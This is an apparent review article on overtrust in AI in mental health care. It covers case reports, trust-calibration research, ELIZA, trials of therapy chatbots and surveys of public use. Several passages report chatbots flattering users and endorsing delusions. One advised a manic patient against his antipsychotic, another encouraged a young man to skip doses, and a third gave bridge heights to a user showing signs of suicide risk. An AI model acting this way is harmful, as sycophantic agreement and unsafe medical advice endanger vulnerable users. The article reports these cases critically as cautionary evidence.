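# Overtrust in AI in Mental Health Care: Public Expectations and Clinicians' Views

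## Overtrust and the uses of AI in mental health care

Overtrust in AI means trusting a system to do more than it can reliably do in a given task. The opposite error is undertrust, which leads people to refuse help that would have worked. In mental health care, overtrust concerns both people who turn to a chatbot when distressed and clinicians who use AI to write notes, screen patients or choose between treatments. Most of today's chatbots run on a large language model, an AI system that learns from text to produce text. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI.

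*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department in England. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. A week earlier he had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, and had since held long conversations with ChatGPT, then running the GPT-4o model. The doctors judged that he was having a manic episode with psychotic features and prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic. He declined it, citing the chatbot's advice as an influence.

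The man later gave his doctors the transcript. When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT replied that it usually brings a loss of insight, then described his asking as a sign of strength. When he asked whether the answers were correct, it replied, "They're correct for your situation, based on what you've told me." Some of the advice was sensible, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but ChatGPT also advised against taking the olanzapine. After his recovery, the man wrote that AI had been reliable at home and at work for years, so he had come to trust it and had stopped listening to his family, friends and doctors.

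Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution to his illness speculative and think the drugs are the more likely cause. Weeks later he refused olanzapine again, this time when doctors judged him capable of deciding, and he continued to recover. The case is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can cause psychosis, but much better evidence that a patient can treat a chatbot's output as a second medical opinion. Recorded cases of this severity are rare. Based on a search of patient records, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* classed 28 of 215,712 patients receiving mental health care (0.013%) as cases of "AI psychosis". The true number is probably higher, because clinicians don't record chatbot use they never ask about.

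Overtrust can also look ordinary. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s, referred to as Hailey, who started using ChatGPT for work emails in 2024 on her boss's recommendation. Over the next two years, she began asking it whether a new partner was losing interest, whether a graduate school would admit her, and whether she and an ex-boyfriend would get back together. She knew about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers. Some replies then opened with a warning that they would be hard to read, and she found those more credible. But she never used it to choose gifts or plan a birthday, tasks on which she trusted her own judgement.

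### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary for such cases comes from research on cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, and disuse as neglect or underuse of it, often because of frequent false alarms. They used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a job without due regard for how well people will then perform.

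Those terms describe behaviour, whereas Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, examines the attitude behind it. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. On this account, reliance is a behaviour and does not always match a person's trust. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, and a person with nobody to call at three in the morning may follow a chatbot's advice without trusting it much.

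Lee and See describe overtrust as a failure of trust calibration, the match between how reliable a person believes a system is and how reliable it is. They plotted trust against the system's capability, with a diagonal line showing where the two match. Overtrust lies above the line, where trust exceeds capability. They called the area below it "distrust", which later writers often call undertrust. Their example of overtrust was the crew of the Royal Majesty, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours because they trusted a faulty navigation system. They illustrated distrust with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

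Lee and See also considered how far people distinguish between a system's functions when deciding whether to trust it, which they called functional specificity. This matters for chatbots because people use the same text box to request a spreadsheet formula and to ask about antipsychotics. The man in the emergency department had good grounds for trusting ChatGPT at work, but he extended that trust to a task where he had no such grounds.

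Three neighbouring terms need separating from overtrust:

- Over-reliance is acting on a system's output when it is wrong. Overtrust tends to produce it, but so can tiredness or a lack of alternatives.
- Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice against contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Armstrong suspects that Hailey's long-standing self-doubt made her prone to it.
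- An outcome expectation is a client's belief, before or early in treatment, about how much it will help. Someone can expect little from a chatbot and still accept every factual claim it produces.

### How to measure over-reliance

Suppose a person receives 100 pieces of advice from a chatbot, 80 of them sound and 20 unsound, and acts on them as follows.

| | Followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
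| Sound advice | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unsound advice | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of unsound advice that the person follows, here 15/20, or 75%. The under-reliance rate is the share of sound advice that the person does not follow, here 8/80, or 10%. If the person believed 95% of the advice was sound when 80% was, the calibration gap is 15 percentage points toward overtrust. A person who put the figure at 60% would have a gap of 20 points toward undertrust.

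The person followed 87 of the 100 pieces of advice, but that total alone does not measure either error and can mislead. This person made the right choice 77 times, by either following sound advice or refusing unsound advice. Someone who followed everything blindly would have been right 80 times, with an over-reliance rate of 100%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, similarly notes that people who accept every suggestion from an accurate system may do well but are merely complying. Appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. A simple count also gives every mistake the same weight, even though one of the 15 might be following a suggestion to stop an antipsychotic and one of the 8 might be refusing a breathing exercise.

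Experimenters usually also record what the person would have done without the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses nearly the same two fractions as the example, but counts only the cases in which the user's first decision differed from the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct answer after receiving wrong advice. Suppose the person in the example was already inclined to do 10 of the 15 unsound things. The advice then changed the person's mind in only 5 of the remaining 10 cases, so taking the first decision into account lowers the over-reliance rate from 75% to 50%.

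Other common measures are looser because they count any change towards the AI's answer, whether or not the person was right to change. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale.

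When researchers measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, over-reliance is not always the larger error. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The second figure rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. But these questions had an answer key. There is none for whether a particular client should leave a marriage, and a person using a chatbot alone does not write down a first answer for later comparison. Armstrong notes that clinicians have no widely accepted, validated instrument for the kind of growing reliance she saw in Hailey.

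High trust alone does not show overtrust. Someone who believes that 95% of a system's advice is sound trusts it heavily, but does not overtrust it if that belief is correct. Surveys can measure how much people trust AI, but identifying overtrust also requires testing how reliable the system is. The patient in *Conversation-based AI for anxiety disorders might lower the threshold* had coped with social anxiety since adolescence by avoiding people, until a job required her to attend meetings and give presentations. She credited advice from ChatGPT with a partial remission, and then went to psychiatric professionals to have the improvement confirmed. Her account does not prove that the advice worked, but calling her trust excessive would require evidence that the advice was bad.

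### What a clinician brings besides knowledge

A user may accurately judge how much a chatbot knows about panic attacks and still be wrong to treat the chatbot as a therapist, because much of what a therapist provides is not information.

Psychiatric diagnosis depends partly on assessment over time. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, it requires a detailed look at the history of symptoms, the trouble they cause, other medical disorders, drug use and other possible diagnoses. The team that treated the man on olanzapine examined him, ran blood tests and heard from his partner, then followed him for several weeks. His symptoms cleared while he stayed off drugs, and towards the end he was taking no antipsychotic, which made schizophrenia less likely. Even then, Shah and Morrin wanted longer follow-up before deciding whether he had bipolar disorder.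 ChatGPT had only what he typed during a week when his account of his own state was unreliable.

Another part is the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who spent hours each day with a chatbot he called Noah, "the only person that understands me". Noah's replies endorsed his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic. His care team learned the extent of this through a peer-support worker who had gained his trust. They talked with him about the danger to his health and avoided arguing over whether Noah was right. With his agreement, they replaced the tablets with long-acting injections, which spared him a daily decision. They also held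 four weekly sessions on AI literacy (knowing what AI systems do, where they fail and how to check them), in which they covered how chatbots work and why they flatter. Over about three months his delusions loosened, and he began to voice disappointment with Noah. Because his medication changed at the same time, it is impossible to say how much the relationship contributed. But the team kept his cooperation while disagreeing with him about his treatment, which a chatbot that endorses whatever the user believes never has to do.

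Therapy also aims to end, leaving the patient independent. Armstrong contrasts this goal with Hailey's use of ChatGPT, which had no stopping point. A friend would have tired of reassuring her, or noticed that the reassurance was making things worse.

Clinicians also owe a duty of care, which requires them to take reasonable steps to protect the people they treat. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Had her therapist known, the duty would have required assessing the danger and, if it was serious, acting on it. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that chatbots may delay referral to a human for people whose depression is worsening, and may be unable to bring in help during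 a crisis. However, the duty may also drive people away. Some will tell a chatbot what they hide from a therapist because a chatbot cannot send them to hospital.

Clinicians' power to act has limits. Doctors detained the man in Shah and Morrin's report under a law that allows 28 days for assessment. When they barred him from using ChatGPT, they had to weigh his legal right to receive information and keep the ban under review.

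Finally, a clinician holds a licence and can lose it. Patients therefore know who is responsible for bad therapy, although a licence does not guarantee good therapy. The law on chatbots is still unsettled. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. Nevada and Illinois passed laws in 2025 that prohibit companies from offering AI as therapy.

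### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

The worry that people would see a program as a therapist dates back to the first chatbot. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian therapist, who often reflects a client's words back. Weizenbaum chose this setting because such a therapist can keep a conversation going without drawing on facts about the world, so the program did not need to store any.

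ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, which its script ranked by importance. It split the sentence around the highest-ranking keyword according to a rule and put the pieces into a template. In Weizenbaum's example, the user types "You are very helpful". The program swaps "you" for "I", picks out "very helpful", and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful?" If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a generic reply such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark it had stored.

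Some users responded to ELIZA with strong feeling. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private, and he wrote in 1976 that brief exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Others later used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than is there. It is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, understanding or intentions to a machine.

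This evidence is thin. The famous reports are anecdotes, with no count of how many users reacted this way and no measure of what they believed. Other observers interpret the same behaviour differently. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term, noticed in the 1980s that many users avoided questions that would confuse the program, and she thought they wanted to keep the illusion going. The media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin describes long sessions with ELIZA as a kind of play. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has said that the secretary needed somewhere to put her feelings, and that her father mistook this need for stupidity. If they are right, some users enjoyed or needed the conversation without believing anything false about the machine, and so did not overtrust it. The program is now far better documented than its effect on users. Researchers found the source code in MIT's archives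 in 2021, and in 2024 a team ran it and reproduced the published conversations almost exactly.

Unlike its successors, ELIZA also gave people hardly any advice to over-rely on, because it mostly returned their own words to them as questions.

### The systems in use

Therapy chatbots are designed to deliver elements of psychological treatment, most often cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. Older ones mostly choose from prewritten replies, which makes them limited but predictable. Newer ones, such as Therabot (tested in a trial published in 2025), generate their own.

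A general-purpose chatbot is built for any subject and has not been tested or approved as a treatment. ChatGPT is the example in most of the cases above. *The Parallel Consultation* cites reports from 2025 that it had 700 million weekly users, 40 million of whom used it for health advice. About 0.15% of users were expressing suicidal thoughts to it each week, which on those figures is roughly a million people. A user who believes that such a chatbot provides real therapeutic care is under a therapeutic misconception, a term from research ethics for volunteers' belief that a study's procedures are treatment meant for them. Trust in AI is also harder to calibrate because systems respond differently. When the man in Shah and Morrin's report later put the same prompt to a different language model, the reply suggested that he speak to a doctor or other health professional.

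People use companion chatbots mainly for company, often through a character with a name and a personality. A general-purpose chatbot can fill the same role if the user gives it a character. In this use, overtrust may have more to do with the relationship than with any piece of advice, as when the 19-year-old counted Noah as a person who understood him.

Clinicians use a different set of tools. Some draft session notes, some screen questionnaires or records for signs of illness or risk, and some recommend treatments. A clinician who trusts these tools too much may sign a note containing a symptom the patient never mentioned, take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, or prescribe a treatment because the software ranked it first. The patient usually bears the harm, and may not know that the clinician used any software.

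## What AI systems have been shown to do in psychotherapy

Most of the evidence on chatbots in psychotherapy concerns whether people who use one for some weeks end up less depressed or anxious than people who don't. Researchers know far less about how well chatbots do the rest of a therapist's work, such as recognising that a client is suicidal or challenging a delusion.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial is of Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth College team built on a large language model and trained further on expert-curated therapy dialogues. Heinz and colleagues published the results in March 2025. As The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* explains, they recruited 210 adults who had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave Therabot to 106 participants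 and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for four more.

Heinz and colleagues measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. They treat a fall of five points as clinically meaningful, and the Therabot group's average fall was larger than that at both times. But the waiting-list group also improved without Therabot, so access to Therabot accounts only for the difference between the groups, which was 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight.

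An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. It lets researchers compare trials that use different questionnaires. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. At four weeks, Therabot's effect was 0.84 for anxiety (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.82 for concerns about weight (0.26 to 1.37). At eight weeks, the effects were 0.79 and 0.63. The intervals are wide enough to include both modest and very large benefits. For depression, Campbell's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* lists an effect of 0.845 at four weeks. Dividing the 3.5-point difference by the standard deviation of the changes gives only about 0.6, so the estimate depends considerably on how it is calculated.

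Staff reviewed Therabot's messages after it sent them and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that staff stepped in 15 times over a safety concern, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected a reply 13 times, for example because Therabot had given medical advice. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so errors were rare per message. But staff made about one correction for every eight users, because only about 100 people used the app. Someone using a similar chatbot at home would have no staff to correct a bad reply. Heinz told Dartmouth's news service that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

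The participants were also unusual. They had answered a social media advertisement, so they were probably more open to AI than most patients. About 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, and around 27% were already receiving another treatment.

### What a waiting list can and cannot show

People tend to join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel better a month later without any help. Researchers can measure that improvement in a waiting-list group. Because participants are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike at the start, and outside events should affect both equally. The Therabot trial is therefore good evidence that getting Therabot was better than having to wait.

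The Therabot trial is much weaker evidence about why users improved more than people on the waiting list. Therabot gave its users elements of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), but also a daily prompt and a reason to expect improvement. People on the waiting list knew they weren't getting the chatbot, and some may have put off seeking other help until their turn came. All participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so hope or disappointment could have changed the scores directly. Comparison with a waiting list also doesn't show whether a chatbot is better than a self-help book or as good as a therapist.

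*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), a small Czech-led trial, compared three groups among 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. One group used ChatMind, an app that delivers solution-focused therapy, which steers people towards small practical steps. Another talked to ordinary ChatGPT, mostly running GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them. The third got nothing. After three weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores had improved in both chatbot groups compared with the untreated group, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Without the ChatGPT group, the result would have looked like support for ChatMind's therapeutic method.

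The trial had so few participants that a modest advantage for ChatMind could easily have gone undetected, and only 39% of ChatMind users completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, so the results do not prove that the method is useless. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression scale.

In a much larger 2026 trial, reported in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety was 2.17 points lower among Kai's users than in the therapy group, on a scale that runs to 21. Reichman University announced in a press release, *Therapy at your fingertips*, that Kai had outperformed human-led group therapy in reducing anxiety.

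That is true, but Kai's lead over the waiting list was almost identical, at 2.15 points, which means the group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety. Outperforming that therapy is poor evidence that a chatbot can match a good therapist. The comparison with the waiting list is more convincing. Kai's users also ended up 1.99 points less depressed than the students who waited, though the three groups did not differ on symptoms of post-traumatic stress. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), most of the advantage remained three months after treatment ended.

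Like Therabot, Kai had human backup. Reichman University describes a support team, on call day and night, that receives an alert when the system detects acute distress. The researchers ran the trial with Kai's maker, and they stress that AI does not replace human treatment, particularly for complex conditions. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, covers students with mild to moderate distress and includes a second experiment comparing Kai with individual therapy, which would be a harder test.

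### Pooled results

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 14 randomised trials of chatbots that generate at least some of their own replies. The average effect on problems such as depression, anxiety and stress was 0.30. The confidence interval ran from 0.004 to 0.59, so it only just excluded zero.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new setting similar to those already studied. It ran from −0.85 to 1.67, or from substantial harm to very large benefit. One reason for this wide range is that the trials differed greatly. Some treated people with depression, while others tried to calm patients before surgery or students learning English. Zhang and colleagues rated none of the trials at low risk of bias and found signs that researchers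 were more likely to publish favourable results.

Reviews from 2026 have not narrowed the range much. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combined 11 trials with 2,220 participants and estimated the effect on depression at 0.46, with an interval that includes zero. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed only CBT chatbots in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*. Across ten trials, they found a clearer effect on depression (0.40, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.62) and almost none on anxiety (0.03).

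Eight of those ten chatbots selected prewritten replies, and an updated search in August 2026 found no further trials that met the review's criteria. The result therefore mostly describes older technology than people use now. Newer chatbots may have different effects. In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials with adolescents and young adults, chatbots reduced depression overall, but the estimate for generative chatbots alone was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

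Campbell compares an effect of 0.25 to 0.33 on depression for CBT chatbots with 0.28 for mental health apps of all kinds, 0.31 for antidepressants and 0.85 for psychotherapy. These figures don't reliably rank the treatments, because the psychotherapy figure comes from a book published in 1980, and antidepressant trials compare the drug with a placebo, which is a tougher standard than a waiting list. The comparison with other apps is fairer and suggests that the chatbots in those older trials added little. Direct comparisons with therapists are more useful but also have problems. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* mentions a trial in which Woebot, a scripted CBT chatbot, did no worse than a clinician-led group, but the trial reported no test of statistical significance.

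### Apparent empathy and the conduct of a session

Language models are good at writing replies that read as empathetic. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions posted on a counselling website, each already answered by a licensed therapist, and had ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama write a second answer. They asked 23 other therapists to rate the answers, without telling them that AI had written some. These therapists and 150 members of the public found the models' answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive than the original ones. Neither group was very good at telling which answers came from a model.

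This result is narrow because the original therapists were answering strangers on a public message board, which is not how they normally work, and each question got a single reply with no follow-up conversation. Wang and colleagues also checked beforehand that no answer was harmful, so their ratings do not measure how often a model writes something harmful.

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) tested something closer to a conversation, using two scripted clients. One was caught in a conflict between his girlfriend and his parents, and the other was depressed, socially anxious and eventually suicidal. Seventeen licensed therapists and seven chatbots replied in text to each message. The chatbots, in the versions available in May 2024, were GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet, the companions Replika and Pi, and two platforms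 for user-made characters, Character.ai and Chai. Raters then counted what the therapists and chatbots did in their replies.

| Average per participant | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed the client | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

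The therapists also read transcripts from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika. They praised the chatbots for validating feelings and reflecting them back, but objected that they rushed to give advice before finding out who the client was. One compared Replika's style to that of a trainee who wants to help and so tells clients what to do. In the case of the man caught between his girlfriend and his parents, the same therapist pointed out that reasoning with a father may be unthinkable in some families, which a chatbot could have learned by asking. However, the script limits what the study can show, because the client's next message was the same whatever the chatbot said and so never answered its questions.

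Professionals who try the products themselves have been more critical. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan had eight professionals, from psychotherapists to crisis volunteers, carry out tasks with Replika, a companion chatbot, and Wysa, which its maker presents as a mental health chatbot. They thought the replies were generic and likely to cause harm, and they worried that users would become dependent. Their trust scores were medium to low for both apps, with no significant difference between them. The study reports the opinions of only eight people, who knew they were judging a machine, and it did not measure patient outcomes.

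Two newer studies examined full sessions. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* describes a study led by Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University, in which a language model handled the basics of a live CBT session but had difficulty adapting to the individual. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, from the British company Limbic, is more favourable. In that study, 227 people had a live session with a licensed CBT therapist, a language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), or the same model plus Limbic software built to guide its clinical reasoning. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts on a standard CBT scale without knowing which kind of session each came from.

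Limbic concludes that AI can equal and even exceed the best human performance on that scale. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but blind scoring by experts is a strength because it removes the prejudice that may have coloured reactions to Wysa and Replika. The scale measures how well someone conducts a session, not whether clients recover or what happens over months of treatment.

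### Recognising a crisis

Scholich's second client most clearly shows how general-purpose and companion chatbots handled suicidal thoughts in 2024. Three of the seven chatbots gave a specific phone number. Gemini did so before the client had mentioned suicide, and kept repeating it. Claude and the Character.ai chatbot did so two messages after the client disclosed suicidal thoughts. Pi wrote "please don't do that", and Replika wrote that there were "many reasons to stick around".

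The therapists were more concerned that the chatbots didn't ask the questions in a basic risk assessment, which establishes whether the person has a plan, the means to carry it out and the intention to do so. In an emergency, therapists who normally avoid giving orders will tell a client to go to hospital and stay on the line until help arrives. The chatbots gave plenty of instructions about family conflict but became tentative when the client was in danger.

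*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Jared Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested how chatbots respond to less obvious signs of danger. In one test, a user said they had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Noni, a commercial therapy chatbot, expressed sympathy about the job and then gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. Because the reply was accurate and friendly, a user would have had no reason to doubt it.

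OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced the models that Scholich tested, so these failures may not describe their current products. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a review from July 2026, cites more recent tests in which the most advanced models of the time still showed substantial gaps in consistency and safety, especially when a case required follow-up over several turns. Those tests predate the models released in the autumn.

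The good safety records in the efficacy trials don't establish that these systems are safe either. Shoshani and colleagues reported no serious adverse events, but Kai could call in a person. Kuta and colleagues recorded no safety incidents with ChatGPT, which had only its built-in safeguards, but they excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment and followed 60 users for three weeks, far too few to detect a rare, serious harm.

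### Challenging harmful beliefs

CBT depends on a therapist being willing to question the client's beliefs. Scholich cites an earlier experiment in which language models were good at spotting unhelpful thoughts but weaker at helping people rework them. In Scholich's own study, the chatbots affirmed and reassured far more often than the therapists did, which fits that pattern.

Delusions are harder for AI systems to handle. When Moore and colleagues presented models including GPT-4o with a user who claimed to be dead, some replies failed to question the claim, which the team attributed to sycophancy. The models also expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. Larger and newer models were not reliably better. A chatbot could therefore agree with the delusions of a person with psychosis while also showing prejudice against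 their diagnosis.

The efficacy trials provide only indirect evidence on this task. Therabot's users became less preoccupied with their weight, and that preoccupation depends partly on beliefs about what weight means. So a chatbot may well help people weaken a belief they already half doubt and want to be rid of. This doesn't show that it can help with a belief the user is defending, as the 19-year-old was when he told Noah that all chemicals are poisons.

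### Sustaining treatment

Many people abandon self-help programmes, and chatbots seem to hold their attention better. In *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024) gave 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either Limbic's app or digital workbooks containing CBT exercises. Over six weeks, people with the app used it 2.4 times as often and for 3.8 times as long as the others used the workbooks, but they did not improve more.

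Time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of benefit. In the Kai trial, 61% of users were still active in week 12, and heavier users tended to improve more. But people who feel better may also be more inclined to keep going, so the correlation doesn't show that using Kai caused the improvement. The measures in these trials would also count Hailey's two years of asking ChatGPT for reassurance as very high engagement, even though heavy use can itself be the problem.

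Lasting benefit is harder to establish. In the meta-analysis of CBT chatbots that Campbell discusses, the effects on depression and anxiety were no longer significant three months later, although Kai's effects did last that long. Even three months is a short follow-up for depression. Zhang and colleagues note that about half of patients relapse after a first episode, which is one reason they see chatbots as a supplement to treatment by a person.

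### Does symptom relief amount to psychotherapy?

Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026), in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, argue that chatbots mostly provide a feeling of being heard and a short-term fall in distress, through what they call structured mirroring. They distinguish these effects from psychological change, which they define as a lasting shift in how people experience themselves and others.

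In one example, a user feels overwhelmed by a mother's decline. The chatbot reflects the pain, says the user seems both worried for the mother and afraid of what her decline will mean, and offers to explore either. Such replies can calm people and help them think, but Mahat-Shamir and colleagues hold that the chatbot is only reorganising what the user has typed. A therapist is a separate person who can see what the client cannot, and the two can fall out and repair their relationship. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues think deeper change often comes from such encounters.

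Much human therapy would also fail this test. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues concede that many approaches aim mainly to reduce symptoms and that even therapy centred on the relationship often achieves little. Health services pay for CBT largely because it lowers scores on questionnaires like the PHQ-9. If that justifies CBT from a person, it is hard to see why the same improvement from a chatbot should count for nothing. The claim that a chatbot cannot offer a new perspective also rests more on literary theory and psychoanalysis than on any experiment, and the three authors accept that it is still unknown whether chatbots can bring about lasting change.

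Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025) discuss how chatbots could help with the shortage of mental health care in *A critical discussion of strategies and ramifications of implementing conversational agents*. Only a third of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in low-income ones, receive treatment from a mental health professional. Some avoid treatment because they fear what others will think, and a chatbot may seem less likely to judge them. The researchers suggest using chatbots in stepped care, where patients begin with the least intensive treatment likely to help and move to more intensive treatment if it fails. Chatbots could also do some of the work between sessions with a human therapist.

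This is a strong case for offering chatbots as a first step, but it depends on somebody noticing when that step has failed. A person who downloads an app has no next step arranged. Herbener and colleagues recognise that replacing practitioners may weaken the monitoring of symptoms, and warn that it could undermine patients' rights and safety.

The ChatMind trial is also relevant to the dispute, but does not resolve it. If ordinary ChatGPT relieves depression as well as an app built around a therapeutic method, the method may matter less than having a sympathetic conversation and expecting it to help. Many psychotherapy researchers believe that empathy and the therapeutic alliance also account for much of what human therapists achieve, whatever their method, so this would not by itself show that neither chatbot was delivering therapy.

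The two papers recommend similar uses, mainly for milder distress and when human care is available, but they disagree about whether this should be called therapy. The name matters for overtrust because people who hear "therapy" may also expect someone to assess them properly and act in an emergency. A fall in PHQ-9 scores is not evidence that an AI system can do either.

| Task | State of the evidence | Main grounds |
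|---|---|---|
| Easing depression over several weeks | Supported | Better than waiting in the Therabot and Kai trials; small to moderate average effects across reviews |
| Writing a single reply that reads as empathetic | Supported | Therapists preferred the models' answers to other therapists' |
| Keeping people engaged for weeks | Supported | More use than workbooks, but no greater benefit |
| Easing anxiety | Mixed | Benefits in the Therabot and Kai trials, none in the pooled trials of CBT chatbots |
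| Conducting a full CBT session | Mixed | High blind ratings in Limbic's study, poor adaptation to individuals in Herbener's |
| Recognising a crisis | Mixed | Uneven replies from 2024 models; staff backed up Therabot and Kai |
| Challenging harmful beliefs | Mixed | Good at spotting unhelpful thoughts, weaker at changing them; some models went along with delusions |
| Treating severe illness without human supervision | Untested in these trials | Therabot and Kai had staff on hand; the ChatMind trial excluded psychiatric patients |
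| Preventing relapse over a year or more | Untested in these trials | The Kai trial's follow-up ended after three months |

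## What the public and patients expect of AI

Surveys can help reveal overtrust only if they measure what people believe AI can do. Most measure whether people use AI or are satisfied with it, which is not enough to identify overtrust. Someone may use a chatbot because it is free, without thinking much of its advice, or may be pleased with advice that was wrong.

### How many people use AI for their mental health

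Estimates of how many people use AI for their mental health vary widely. WBUR, a Boston radio station, cites a poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which 16% of US adults had done so in the past year. OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a December 2025 survey of 507 adults for George Mason University, in which 53.6% said they used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and about 15% did so every day.

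The higher figure is hard to believe as a share of all adults. It exceeds the 49% who said they used chatbots for any purpose in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 Americans, reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Wording probably explains part of the difference, since psychological support has no agreed definition. A student who asks ChatGPT how to sleep before an exam is managing stress, but might not describe that as using AI for mental health.

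Estimates also depend on whom researchers count. For *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues surveyed 584 Israeli adults who already used generative AI and found that 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support. If the same share of the 49% of American adults who use chatbots did so, that would be about 14% of all American adults, which is close to KFF's figure.

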